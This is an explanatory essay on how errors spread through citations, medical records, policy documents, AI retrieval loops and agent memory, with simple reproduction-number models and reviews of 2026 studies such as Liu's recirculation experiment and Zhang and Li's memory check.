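The belief also reached people who decide which research to fund. Greenberg requested 27 funded grant proposals from the US National Institutes of Health and received nine. Eight of them cited the evidence selectively or presented unsupported statements as fact, and some used those statements to justify the proposed research. This case comes closer than most to showing that decision-makers relied on an error, though the agency might have funded the same projects anyway.

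Greenberg did not test whether the belief was true. Because he chose the example himself, the study cannot show how often scientific beliefs develop this way. He also classified the citations himself, with a second researcher checking 17% of the papers. His simulation did show that selective citing alone was enough to keep five of the six critical papers in this network obscure. When every supportive statement also cited the critical evidence available at the time, those five became authorities, according to an algorithm that ranks papers by their citation links.

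### The article that Ben Williamson did not write

The papers Greenberg studied cited real work, but Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, found academics citing an article that did not exist. "Education Governance and Datafication" was attributed to him and Nelli Piattoeva, with whom he had published on related topics. The University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026) reports that he told *The Observer* the article had acquired a "life of its own". By late 2025, the nonexistent article had a Google Scholar entry with 43 citations.

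Google Scholar can list articles that do not exist, as the librarian Aaron Tay (2025) explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. It extracts the references from each paper it indexes and tries to match them with documents. If it finds no match, it can create an entry from the reference alone, labelled "[CITATION]". The entry shows a title and a count of citing papers, but has no abstract and usually no link to the text. This is useful for real works that Google cannot reach, such as books that exist only in print. But an invented article gets the same kind of entry, and each new paper that cites it raises the count.

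Being cited therefore makes a work look real. Information Matters notes that many researchers assume a paper must exist if it appears in Google Scholar. AI tools can make a similar mistake. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find Williamson's article, it said the article existed and pointed to a journal page that only cited it. Two other large indexes, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, seem to avoid the problem by listing only references they can match to a document, although a loose match could still count an invented reference as a citation of a real paper.

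Tay argues that people produced such references long before language models, through typing errors and careless copying. As evidence, he points out that Google Scholar dated two of the papers with Williamson's phantom reference to 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release, though he warns that the dates might be wrong.

A reader who commented on Tay's post went through the 44 works then listed as citing the article. The 2019 paper cited a different work by one of the two authors, and the journal's records indicated that it had received the "2021" paper in 2025. All 41 works that the reader could check dated from 31 December 2023 or later, and nearly all were from 2025.

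The reader also found at least 30 different versions of the reference among the 43 citations. Nine cited nonexistent Routledge books with varying subtitles and years, and four cited encyclopedia entries with different invented identifiers. Only three papers contained identical references to a nonexistent journal article. About 70% of the references were distinct, compared with under a quarter of the misprints in citations of Kosterlitz and Thouless. By Simkin and Roychowdhury's reasoning, this much variety suggests that the reference was invented repeatedly. Most of the citations were probably new errors that Google Scholar had grouped under one entry.

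Language models are likely to invent the Williamson reference repeatedly. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a paper on this reference. The paper found that models assemble such citations predictably from real authors, journals, dates and keywords. This weakens the misprint test for recent papers, because two authors can get the same false reference from a chatbot without copying each other.

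Tay's broader claim is still right, but a different case supports it better. Harzing's *The mystery of the phantom reference* describes a made-up article that the publisher Elsevier had used only to illustrate its preferred reference format. Nearly 400 articles in the Web of Science database cited it. Harzing had published the story by November 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and attributes 90% of the citations to Procedia, a series of conference papers. Many authors may have written in a template and forgotten to delete the sample reference. If so, they never believed the article was real, but nobody removed the citations before publication.

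### Entries that exist only as citations

Zhao, Wang and colleagues, who estimated the number of fabricated references in four large collections, also looked for entries like Williamson's. In *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, they counted a reference as "citation-only" if they could not match it to any document but found it in Google Scholar, either as a citation entry or as an exact title in another indexed paper. The rate of such references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections. Zhao and colleagues warn that this may make fabricated references harder to detect, because authors and automated tools check references by looking them up in search engines like Google Scholar.

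Much of the rise may come from new fabrications that nobody has copied, so it does not show that authors are copying one another's fabricated references. The count includes works mentioned only once, and Google Scholar can create an entry from the same paper in which the researchers found the reference. Some citation-only works are also real but obscure. In one robustness check, the researchers accepted works with just two citations as real, and fabricated references still rose sharply, so many of them must have had no more than one recorded citation.

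The main estimate required three citations, so Williamson's nonexistent article, with 43, would have counted as real.

### When errors spread

These cases suggest that an error spreads more easily when it is convenient, appears in a review, or has a source that is hard to reach. However, none of the studies compared these errors, all of which spread, with similar ones that died out.

A citation can be convenient because it saves effort, as when an author copies a reference instead of finding the article, or because the claim it supports is useful. If β amyloid damages muscle, researchers can build animal models, test treatments and apply for grants. A failure to find it gives them little more to write about, and Greenberg thinks this is one reason even researchers who reported negative results rarely cited them again. A Birkbeck academic argues in *On citations, AI, and 'not reading'* (2025)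 that the basic problem is the use of references as signals, not AI. An author who needs a reference mainly for show has little reason to open the work or check whether a journal has retracted it.

Reviews matter to the spread of errors because so many authors start from them. The evidence for this comes mainly from Greenberg's single citation network, but it fits the misprint model, in which an error spreads further the more places there are to copy it from. A heavily cited review quickly creates many such places. Readers also have less reason to check the original experiments, since they expect the review's authors to have weighed them already.

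Errors about a source are less likely to be corrected when the source is hard to obtain. Gwern gives the example of the psychologist David McClelland, who published several books through his own consulting company. Some have hundreds of citations, but Gwern could not find them for sale or in WorldCat, a global library catalogue, and doubts that everyone who cited them obtained a copy. Errors also occur when a source is easy to obtain, as when physicists miscopied references to an article in a standard journal.

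Even people trying to correct an error may rely on a source they cannot find. In 1981 Hamblin wrote that spinach was thought to be rich in iron because of a misplaced decimal point. Sutton looked for the decimal error in 2010, found no sign of it and concluded that the correction was itself a myth. Hamblin thought he had got the story from *Reader's Digest*. Rekdal then found the *Reader's Digest* story, but the magazine had published it eight years after Hamblin's article. According to Gwern, another researcher later traced a decimal error to figures for the iron content of beans, which Hamblin had apparently confused with spinach.

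Nobody can find the source of a fabricated reference, because it does not exist. But a careful author who searches for the article and fails to find it may still assume it is real. Old books and articles in obscure journals can also be hard to find, and a Google Scholar entry with dozens of citations suggests that other people have found the text.

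## How errors spread inside organizations and through AI retrieval

Researchers can trace a misprint through published papers, but they have rarely followed an error from one internal report to the next because most organizations keep these documents private. Hospitals are the main exception. Their electronic records show who wrote each note and when, and clinicians often reuse one another's text.

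### How much of a medical record is copied

A clinician usually has to write a new note at each visit, and every day for a hospital patient, even when little has changed. The quickest way is to paste in an earlier note and edit it. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) measured duplicated text in 104 million notes on adult patients, written in the University of Pennsylvania's health system between 2015 and 2020. It counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. By that measure, 50.1% of the 33 billion words were duplicates.

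Of the duplicated text, 45.9% came from a note by a different author. This kind of copying matters most for the spread of errors, because the person pasting the text may not know where it came from or whether it was ever right. The figure is approximate because the researchers assumed that the most recent note containing a passage was its source, and some matches came from templates that many clinicians share.

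Duplicated text rose from 33.0% of the total in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Part of that rise may come from the method, because the collection began in January 2015, so a passage copied from a 2014 note would have looked new. But Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) also found an increase using a different method in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*. They used logs from the records system Epic, which show whether an author typed, pasted or automatically inserted each character, to study one intensive care unit in Portland, Oregon. In notes by residents (doctors in training), pasted text rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022, while text they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%.

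Steinkamp and colleagues attribute copying in patient notes to practical needs rather than individual carelessness. Some facts about a patient stay true for years, few people have time to read old notes, and copying a fact into the latest note keeps it visible. They warn that a ban on copying would leave the same information scattered across hundreds of notes, but also that copying creates "viral copies of errata", too numerous to correct, in a system with no way to mark a statement as wrong. The warning about errata is plausible, but they measured duplicated text, not errors.

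### Errors in the copied text

Grattan and colleagues looked for errors in text pasted into resident notes. They drew a random sample of 180 notes from 2022 and dropped seven for technical reasons. A reviewer then compared the pasted passages with primary records such as medication logs, radiology reports and signed orders, and found 521 errors, about three per note. At least one error appeared in 86% of the notes.

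Most of the errors, 320 of them, were omissions. In one case, the pasted plan left out an order for the antibiotic ampicillin every four hours, although the order was in the medication log. Another 143 statements contradicted the primary records, such as a note that the team was "holding quetiapine" while the patient was still receiving the drug. The remaining 58 were out of date. One note repeated an earlier statement that a patient's blood oxygen measure had improved and the team was stopping dobutamine, a heart drug, but the measure had since fallen and the team had restarted the drug.

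An outdated statement in a patient's record is hard to trace as an inherited error, because it was correct in the original note and became false when somebody copied it into a later one. Checking it against the original would confirm it, and only a comparison with the patient's current condition would reveal the problem. The same can happen to a staffing figure or a market price in an office report.

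The study is weaker evidence that copying causes errors in general. The reviewer saw only the pasted text, so the study can't show whether typed text would have contained fewer errors. Notes with a larger share of pasted text had more outdated statements, although the correlation was weak (0.22). They did not have more omissions or contradictions, which made up almost nine-tenths of the errors. Because the reviewer examined a random sample of notes, the study also can't show how many later notes repeated a given error or whether any errors harmed a patient.

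In *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, a study of clinicians' views, every respondent said that copying can make notes less accurate. Some admitted forgetting to update text they had pasted, especially on busy shifts.

### What AI-drafted notes have changed

Many hospitals now use "ambient" AI software, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of a network of emergency departments, found that AI-assisted notes contained less text copied from earlier notes. That could slow the spread of old errors, because the software drafts each note from the current consultation.

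The study did not measure accuracy, omissions or invented content, so these notes may contain fewer inherited errors but more new ones. A drop in copied text is also imperfect evidence of a drop in inherited errors. An AI tool that reads the old record can restate a wrong diagnosis in new words, and a search for repeated runs of ten words would miss it. As AI tools write more of the notes, the method Steinkamp and colleagues used will therefore detect a smaller share of the errors that pass from one note to the next.

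### A health policy with missing sources

The medical studies track text from note to note but contain little evidence about what anyone did because of an error. Two cases from 2026 provide more evidence about how errors affect decisions.

One example is a lawsuit over the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program, which funds local projects through the US Department of Health and Human Services. The department's two funding notices for 2026 required projects to teach "body literacy", which it described as a clear understanding of how a healthy body works. In August the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) found that the new policy was probably unlawful. Its opinion quotes a declaration by Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, who looked up the seven articles the notices cited and could not find five of them as cited. Two appeared to be entirely made up, and the other three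 had titles similar to those of real articles in different journals.

According to Crosscheck's analysis of the case, *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), even the real articles did not support the department's statements. One article was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners, but the department cited it for a statement about adolescents' sexual decisions. If the analysis is right, these references contained quotation errors as well as wrong publication details.

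The judge, Christopher Cooper, called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" but did not find that anyone at the department had used AI. He wrote only that the studies "appear" not to exist or not to support the claims, because the ruling was preliminary and the government had barely argued the merits. He also objected to vague terms, large, unexplained changes in policy, and the department's failure to address evidence against abstinence-only teaching.

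*Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred the department from carrying out the 2026 policy until a final ruling. The court did not restore the grants the department had already cancelled, which were worth tens of millions of dollars according to *Community health grants spared for now* (HealthDay, 2026).

This case links false references to a decision more closely than the Australian Deloitte case does, partly because a US court reviewing a government agency considers only the reasons the agency gave when it acted. The plaintiffs therefore did not have to prove that officials would have dropped body literacy if they had known about the missing articles. Even so, the officials may well have wanted the policy first and looked for references afterwards. Crosscheck suggests this, pointing out that the law required evidence for the main grants and that the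 footnotes appeared exactly where the department had none.

The ruling does not trace the references to earlier or later documents, though the department probably adapted one notice from the other, since both discuss body literacy in a passage with five footnotes. An error in a document with enough authority can evidently do damage without a long chain of copying. If the rules had stood, grant recipients would have had to design their classes around body literacy, even if they never cited the articles.

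### The staffing report in Wellington

The other case concerns a NZ$435,000 report that Deloitte wrote for Wellington City Council. According to RNZ's *Deloitte report suggests Wellington City Council has 330 more staff* (2025), Deloitte compared the council's full-time staff per 1,000 households with a benchmark. The report's main finding was that the council had 330 more staff than it should, and that cutting them would save an average of $33.9 million.

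The number was wrong, but not because of invented sources. Wong (2026) reports in *Mayor: 'Large chunks' of Deloitte report was written by AI* that Deloitte double-counted current employees with vacant roles and used three-year-old employment data from the Taxpayers' Union, a campaign group. According to an August 2026 council paper, the firm also counted every employee at a full-time salary regardless of hours, which helped overstate staffing costs by $21.5 million. It also treated any role with "project" in the title as a duplicate. The council gave a more accurate figure of 284 but did not correct for other doubtful assumptions.

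The evidence that AI caused any of these errors is thin. The mayor, Andrew Little, said in a radio interview that "large chunks" of the report were "written by AI", but did not say which. Deloitte said that it uses AI tools where appropriate, that a person must sign off every finding, and that it stood by the conclusions. An analyst working without AI could have made all of the errors that the council listed. Like the outdated statements in the intensive care notes, the old employment figures may have been right when they were compiled, but they were wrong for the year in which Deloitte used them.

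Reuse is easier to find here than in the health department case, but the evidence is weak. In the radio commentary *Wellington Council's been caught keeping secrets from ratepayers again*, du Plessis-Allan said "a recent report" suggested the council might have "a couple of hundred staff" to get rid of. This was probably Deloitte's report. If so, its conclusion reached listeners without the author's name, the exact number or the method, so they had nothing to check.

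There is also no good evidence that anyone lost a job because of the wrong number. In September 2026 the council decided on a net cut of 47 jobs. The Public Service Association's *Wellington City Council job cuts a short-sighted hit to the capital* (2026), a statement from the union for council workers, attributes the cuts to the council's budget. The union had attacked the report from the start, so it had good reason to blame the report for the cuts if it could. Inside Government (2025) quotes the union's complaint that the fine print told readers to validate the assumptions and not to rely on them for decisions. The council had also removed 58 roles before it published the report. The 330 figure may still have made later cuts easier to defend.

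Some critics of these documents exaggerated when recounting the problems. Crosscheck states that five of the seven health articles "were not real", although three were garbled references to articles that exist. Six days after Little's vague remark on the radio, the Public Service Association called Deloitte's work "an AI-penned report".

### The retrieval loop

A person who pastes an old paragraph has at least seen it. An AI system connected to a document store can reuse a paragraph that nobody in the office has opened for years. It does this through *retrieval*, the step in which the system searches stored documents and puts what it finds into its input before answering. If people then file the answers, retrieval becomes a loop:

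1. An employee files a page that an AI system wrote. The page contains an error.
2. Search software adds the page to its index, often as a set of short passages.
3. Months later, somebody asks an AI system about the same subject. The system searches the index and selects the passages that seem most relevant.
4. The system places those passages in the model's input along with the question.
5. The model writes an answer that restates the error, and the person files the answer as a new page.

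The next search can return two pages containing the error. They may use different words and carry different names, which makes them look like independent sources that agree. The loop can happen without any change to the model, so it is a separate problem from training a model on generated text.

An error can drop out at any of these steps. Search may rank another page higher, the model may leave the error out, or nobody may save the answer. How often an error gets through every step determines its reproduction number, the average number of later documents that inherit it from one document. No study has measured the whole loop in a real organization, but several experiments have tested parts of it.

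Searching by relevance is a poor way to filter out errors. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) gives the example of a stored note that Alice graduated in 2015, when the source gives 2012. The false note is as relevant to a question about Alice's education as a true one, and just as recent, so even a search system that works perfectly will find it.

AI-written pages may even have an advantage in search. *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) simulated a question-answering system and repeatedly added its generated answers to the collection it searched. According to the summary in *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026), these answers could displace human-written material in the rankings. *Breaking the Spiral* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, linked the build-up of erroneous documents to repeated failures on particular questions. Good documents therefore may not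 dilute the bad ones, because a correct human-written page that stays in the collection does not help if it ranks below the handful of passages the model receives.

### An experiment on recirculated articles

Liu's own experiment, from October 2026, skips the search step and tests what models do with AI-written text once it is in their input. Liu chose twelve facts and made a false version of each by changing one detail. For example, NASA held a briefing about Mars in Washington in September 2015, and the false version moved it to Houston. Four models then wrote short news-style articles about each fact over five rounds, with two articles per round. No model received another model's articles.

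For the first two rounds, each model worked from one shared history. The experiment then split into two branches. In the recirculation branch, the model's input included the two articles it had written in the previous round. In the comparison branch, outside material replaced those articles. Everything else in the input stayed the same, so a difference between the branches should come from reusing the model's own articles.

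Afterwards one of the four models, GLM-5.3-Flash, read every article, including its own, and recorded whether it contained the complete false claim and whether it endorsed the claim. In the last round, the complete claim appeared in 85 of 96 articles in the comparison branch and 92 of 96 in the recirculation branch, a difference of 7.29 percentage points. Fewer articles endorsed the claim in the recirculation branch, 14 compared with 22, a difference of 8.33 points.

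| Model | False claim present, outside material | False claim present, recirculated | Claim endorsed, outside material | Claim endorsed, recirculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24 | 24 | 3 | 6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22 | 22 | 7 | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 22 | 23 | 4 | 3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17 | 23 | 8 | 2 |
| All four (of 96 articles) | 85 | 92 | 22 | 14 |

Six of the seven additional articles came from Kimi. Without Kimi's articles, the count rises only from 68 to 69 out of 72. The 95% confidence interval for the overall increase, 2.08 to 13.54 points, excludes zero, but Liu calculated it by resampling the twelve facts, so it doesn't account for an unusual choice of models. The interval for endorsement runs from a fall of 22.92 points to a rise of 6.25, so that decrease could be due to chance. However, Qwen3.8-Flash, which judged the last round's articles separately, found changes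 in the same directions, with the false claim rising from 79 articles to 84 and endorsement falling from 19 to 9.

The inputs were also weighted heavily toward the false version. Of the twelve items each model received at a time, six stated the false version and only two the correct one. In the comparison branch, most of the outside material in the other two places was also false, so 89% of the comparison articles already contained the false claim, which left little room for an increase. An organization whose documents are mostly right could see a larger effect or none at all, and this experiment cannot show which.

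### Why a hedged error still travels

Despite those limits, Liu's distinction between containing a claim and endorsing it is useful. One generated article on the NASA briefing said that "most community posts place the event in Houston", while others placed it in Washington. The article does not take a side, and a strict fact-checker might pass it because it accurately describes the conflicting material the model received. But it contains the event, the date and the wrong city, so the next writer could repeat the error from this article alone.

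An article that places the briefing in Washington without mentioning Houston gives the next writer nothing false to copy. One that mentions Houston to reject it repeats the wrong city but includes the correction. An article that leaves the location unresolved is harder to handle, because a model asked for a fair summary has good reason to include both cities. In the final round, Houston appeared without an explicit rejection in all eight recirculated articles on the briefing, compared with six of eight in the comparison branch. None of the recirculated articles endorsed Houston, compared with two in the comparison branch.

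A later writer may drop the hedge from a claim, as researchers did when they cited a paper's suggestion about muscle disease as an established fact. On average, Liu's models did not do this. If anything, they became more cautious about the false claims they repeated over the three rounds after the split. The experiment therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that an error can remain available for reuse in documents that sound careful. An institution that checks only what its reports assert would miss errors in hedged claims.

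Rewriting can also change how specific a claim is. In the final round, the recirculated articles included fewer vague or incomplete versions of the false claims than the comparison articles (two against six) and more complete ones. These numbers are small, but they fit earlier experiments by Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in which language models repeatedly summarised a text and passed the summary on. According to Liu, some kinds of content survived this process more readily than others. An error that includes a name, number or city may therefore be more likely to last than a vague one, although neither study set out to test that.

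### What happened when Liu removed the false details

If recirculated articles spread errors by carrying specific details, deleting those details should reduce the spread. Liu tested this on articles from the second round. An AI system replaced "place the event in Houston" with "place it in one location" and made similar edits for other facts, leaving the correct version, the hedging and the word count unchanged. Two models then wrote new articles from either the original or the edited versions.

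The edits made almost no difference. Across the twelve facts, the false claim appeared without a rejection in 35 of 48 articles written from the originals and 36 of 48 written from the edited versions. A repeat of the test produced 36 in each group. One model that had received the edited article on the NASA briefing again wrote that most community posts placed the event in Houston.

The model could do so because the other items in its input still contained "Houston". Correcting a derived document does little good while its sources remain in the store and search keeps returning them. The test was also weak because the editing system found acceptable changes for only 28 of the 60 articles, including those on three extra facts. The edits did work for one model on one of those extra facts, a false quotation. The error appeared in both articles written from the originals and in neither of those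 written from the edited versions, and the repeat gave the same result. Deleting copies may work better in an ordinary office, where an error often has a single source, than in an experiment that keeps supplying the error.

### Errors in the memory of AI agents

AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, often keep their own document store. They write down facts as they work and look them up later, so an error in those notes can mislead an agent for the rest of the task. The agent may reuse the error before any person has a chance to notice it.

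Zhang and Li tested how much such errors matter and whether a check before storage would stop them. They built three sets of test material in which exactly half of the candidate facts were false. They chose this proportion to make the tests comparable, so it is not an estimate of how many errors real agents store. In the simplest set, an AI model wrote short passages about subjects such as a recipe or a spacecraft mission, then five correct facts and five altered ones for each.

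An agent that stored everything scored only 0.474 on questions about these passages, as measured by F1, which rates how closely answers match the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhang and Li then added a check in which the system asked a model five times how strongly the source supported each fact, and stored the fact only if the average rating was at least 0.7 out of 1. Contamination fell from 50% to 1.2%, no correct facts were lost, and the F1 score rose to 0.840. They treat this result as an upper bound, because the passages were short and clear and the same family of models wrote the errors and checked for them.

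The check worked much less well on real conversations into which the researchers had planted false details. In one set, contamination fell only to 34.1%, and the check also removed 42% of the correct facts. In the other, contamination fell to 36.7%, and the check removed 7% of the correct facts. Answers barely improved in either set, but that result means little because the researchers had already put the correct facts into the agent's memory so that it could always find them.

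Those correct facts also made checking easier. In the conversation tests, the system checked each new statement against what was already in memory, and the researchers had made sure the correct facts were there first. In ordinary use, an error may be stored first, and the check could then accept later statements that agree with it and reject a correction.

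## A model of how contamination grows or dies out

Studies have measured how often errors enter documents, and fewer have measured how readily people and AI systems copy them. Two small models illustrate the combined effect of these rates. Their inputs are invented, so an institution would have to measure its own before relying on the results.

### Following a single error

Suppose a document contains a wrong claim and k later documents use that claim. Each of them takes over the error with probability h, since some writers go back to the source or leave the detail out. A check then catches an inherited error with probability d before anyone reuses the new document. The error's reproduction number is then

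R = kh(1 − d)

The first document leads on average to R affected documents, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, counting the first document, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R). If R is above 1, the expected number of newly affected documents grows with every round of copying.

With two later uses (k = 2) and an 80% chance of inheritance (h = 0.8), the outcome depends heavily on the check:

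| Inherited errors caught (d) | R | Expected number of affected documents |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.28 | keeps growing |
| 50% | 0.80 | 5 |
| 80% | 0.32 | about 1.5 |

The contamination here stops growing once checks catch 37.5% of inherited errors, so even a check that misses three in five would be enough. Just above that threshold, small improvements in checking greatly reduce the expected total. Raising d from 40% to 50% cuts it from 25 documents to 5.

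Because these figures are averages, some errors die out by chance even when R is above 1. At R = 1.28, about 32% do if every document has exactly two later uses. R also doesn't show how quickly errors spread. At 1.28, the tenth round of copying produces about 12 affected documents on average, bringing the total to about 50. Ten rounds might take ten years in an office that writes annual reports, but ten hours for an AI agent that rereads and rewrites its notes every hour.

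An institution could estimate R by tracing known errors. If a finished chain contains 1/(1 − R) documents on average, R equals 1 minus the ratio of separate mistakes to documents containing them. Simkin and Roychowdhury counted 196 misprints in citations of one physics paper, with 45 distinct versions. These counts give an R of about 0.77, or higher if authors are still copying the misprints.

### The wrong share of the whole store

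R describes the fate of one error, but a person who relies on a document store also needs to know its contamination, the share of all its claims that are wrong. Call that share x, and let x′ be the share one period later:

x′ = (1 − a)(1 − c)x + a(1 − d)[u(x + (1 − x)m) + (1 − u)p]

The inputs are:

- a, the share of the store's claims that new ones replace each period
- c, the share of wrong claims among the remaining old ones that staff correct
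- u, the share of new claims that writers copy from the store
- m, the chance that copying turns a right claim into a wrong one
- p, the chance that a freshly written claim is wrong
- d, the share of wrong new claims that a check catches and corrects

The first term covers old errors that survive, and the second covers errors in new claims. A copied claim is wrong if it was already wrong in the store or if the writer garbled it, and a fresh claim is wrong with probability p.

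If writers copy perfectly and nobody checks anything (m = c = d = 0), the share of wrong claims settles at p. No amount of faithful copying raises this share by itself, because a random selection of claims from the store contains the same share of errors as the store. The growth at R = 1.28 is consistent with this because it describes a number of documents, not a share. People copy right claims too, so in a growing store the number of wrong claims can rise while their share stays the same.

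Faithful copying slows changes in contamination in either direction. Suppose better AI systems cut p from 3% to 1% in a store that replaces a fifth of its claims each year. With no copying, contamination would fall halfway to its new level in about three years. If 60% of new claims were copied from the store, it would take more than eight years.

Imperfect copying does raise the share. With u = 0.6, m = 0.02 and p = 0.03, contamination settles at about 5.8%, nearly twice the error rate of fresh writing. The reason is that a typical claim has gone through u/(1 − u), or 1.5, rounds of copying, and each adds a 2% chance of garbling. Checks and corrections bring the share back down, as these results for a = 0.2 show:

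| Garbled in copying (m) | Old errors corrected (c) | New errors caught (d) | Contamination settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| 2% | 0% | 0% | 5.8% |
| 2% | 5% | 0% | 3.9% |
| 2% | 0% | 30% | 2.9% |
| 2% | 5% | 30% | 2.1% |

The two models are consistent. In the second row, garbling and fresh writing each make 1.2% of new claims wrong, for a total of 2.4%. R is about 0.59 in this case, and dividing 2.4% by 1 − R gives the 5.8%.

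The result is sensitive to how much writers copy and how often copying garbles a claim. If writers took 90% of new claims from the store, contamination would settle near 18%. If copying garbled 8% of claims, the rate at which Baethge and Jergas found major quotation errors in medical articles, it would settle at about 13%. Garbled claims also include those that go out of date before they are copied, like the treatment statements in the intensive care notes.

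An early measurement can be falsely reassuring. A store that starts with no errors and follows the second row would be only 2% wrong after five years, although it is heading for 5.8%.

Studies of AI agents' memory have derived steady states of the same kind. In *RoMeRL* (2026), the share of an agent's memory that is wrong depends on how often right entries turn wrong and how often the system repairs wrong ones. *Darwinian Memory* (2026) describes a memory of past action sequences, where the rate of exploring new sequences affects how fast the system reaches its steady state but not the state itself. Likewise, if nobody corrects old claims (c = 0), replacing documents faster (a higher renewal rate a) brings contamination to its final level sooner but doesn't change that level.

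### A decay model with no repair

A much gloomier result appears in a paper on references in AI survey articles. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, models the share of good references after t generations of papers as

G(t) = G(0)(1 − p)^t

İlter sets p at 17%, the share of references that the study's software failed to match to any work. The good share then falls to 83% after one generation and 47.5% after four, with a half-life of 3.7 generations. İlter compares the process to Muller's ratchet, the irreversible build-up of harmful mutations in asexual populations.

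The share equation becomes this model when writers copy everything (u = 1), nobody corrects or catches anything (c = d = 0), new claims replace the whole store in each generation (a = 1), and copying introduces errors into 17% of correct claims (m = 0.17). Contamination then rises toward 100%. If writers instead took 40% of their references directly from the original works, also with a 17% error rate, contamination would level off at about 34%.

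The larger problem is that İlter measured the share of references that were bad at one time and used it as the rate at which good references turn bad each time someone copies them. If 17% of fresh references were bad and authors copied faithfully, the share would stay at 17%. İlter's data fit that better, since they show no significant trend over 16 months. İlter calls this an "equilibrium", but the paper's formula reaches equilibrium only when every reference is bad. İlter acknowledges that the model assumes uniform mixing and no repair, and that heavily cited papers get more scrutiny.

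### Feedback between society and AI

Neither the share equation nor the decay model lets an AI system get worse as the documents around it do. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, add that feedback. They track two quantities, the average distortion in what people believe (e) and the distortion in what AI systems produce (q), both measured as distance from the truth. In simplified notation, the equations are

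e′ = se + bq

q′ = γq + (1 − γ)e

People's distortion in the next period comes from what they pass to one another, with strength s = α(1 − δ)(1 − μ), and from what they take from AI, with strength b = (1 − δ)μ(1 − κ). Here α is how strongly people amplify distortions as they pass them on, δ is the share that verification or forgetting removes, μ is the share of information that people get from AI, and κ is the share of the AI's distortion that a regulator filters out. The AI's distortion is a mixture of its old distortion and people's, because developers retrain it partly on what people write.

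Distortions die away if s + b is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. The speed of retraining, set by γ, affects how fast they shrink or grow, but not which they do. Bos and Bosi compare the whole system's growth factor to a disease's reproduction number.

Bos and Bosi's formula does not support their conclusion that a society that relies more on AI needs stronger filtering. Without filtering, s + b is a weighted average of α(1 − δ), for information from people, and 1 − δ, for information from AI. Since 1 − δ is always below 1, the system can become unstable only if α(1 − δ) exceeds 1, which means that people would amplify errors even without AI. The rising requirement they describe applies to societies where α(1 − δ) is below 1, and the filtering required there is zero.

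Where filtering is needed, greater use of AI reduces the amount required. With α = 1.5 and δ = 0.2, the regulator must filter out 75% of the AI's distortion if people get 20% of their information from AI. The requirement falls to 33% when AI supplies 30% of their information and to zero at 50%, because AI displaces conversations that amplify errors. This is hardly a reason to use more AI, since the model assumes that AI passes on society's average distortion without exaggerating it, while people may exaggerate. An extension of the model could reverse the result, because in it Bos and Bosi assume that people verify less when AI content is more common and less accurate.

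The full model also leaves out fresh errors, so when it is stable, all distortion eventually disappears. The share equation is more realistic on this point for a document store, because some contamination remains as long as new writing contains mistakes. In a simpler version of the model, Bos and Bosi hold the AI's distortion constant, and society's distortion settles at bq/(1 − s), which has the same form as the 5.8% calculation. Their equations are approximations for small distortions, so they can show that errors would start to grow but not how large they would become.

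Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, models a similar loop as an epidemic in which AI models contaminate collections of data and the data contaminate the next models. Wang's reproduction number is 1.10 in an optimistic scenario, 2.62 in a middle one and 6.63 in a pessimistic one. Wang presents these as illustrations, not measurements. They describe the spread of AI-generated text, true or false, so they are not estimates of R for errors. The sixfold range shows how much such a number depends on inputs that nobody has measured well.

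### Heavily reused documents

The formula R = kh(1 − d) uses the same k for every document, but a few documents supply most of what later ones copy. Using an average k can badly understate R if the documents that draw on many sources are also widely used, as with review articles.

Suppose nine in ten documents draw on one earlier document and are each used as a source by one later document. The tenth is a review that draws on eleven earlier documents and is used by eleven later ones. The average number of later uses is still two, but 55% of the copies of an error are in reviews, so a document that has inherited the error is used 6.5 times on average. With h = 0.8 and a check that catches half of the inherited errors, R is 2.6 instead of 0.8, so the error spreads instead of dying out.

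The same arithmetic shows that checking the reviews does the most good. Catching 90% of inherited errors there and none elsewhere lowers R to 0.84, although only a tenth of the documents get checked.

Wang's simulations show that averaged equations can fit poorly when some AI models get much more traffic than others. When contamination spread through a dense network of data collections and models of similar importance, the equations matched the simulation closely, with an R² (a measure of fit) above 0.96. When a fifth of the models got ten times as much traffic, R² fell to 0.29. Bos and Bosi also find that filtering the most influential sources works better than spreading the same effort evenly. In their model, the concentration of influence affects only whose errors dominate, not the threshold for growth, because they fix the overall strength of amplification separately.

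### Repeated errors that look like confirmation

In both small models, writers copy a wrong claim in proportion to how common it is. An AI system that finds the same wrong claim in several documents may instead treat the repetition as evidence that the claim is true.

In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on AI agents that answered questions from a store of records and added each answer to it. A store began with ten records about an invented fact, such as a company's revenue. At each of 150 steps, the agent saw eight randomly chosen records and answered the question. No records were removed.

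Of 220 runs that began with nine false records out of ten, 173 ended with mostly false records, 39 ended with mostly true ones, and only eight ended with between 31% and 51% of their records false. In two runs of the same model, the agent saw seven false records out of eight at the first step. In one run it answered correctly anyway, and 7% of its records were false at the end. In the other it repeated the error, and 99% were false at the end.

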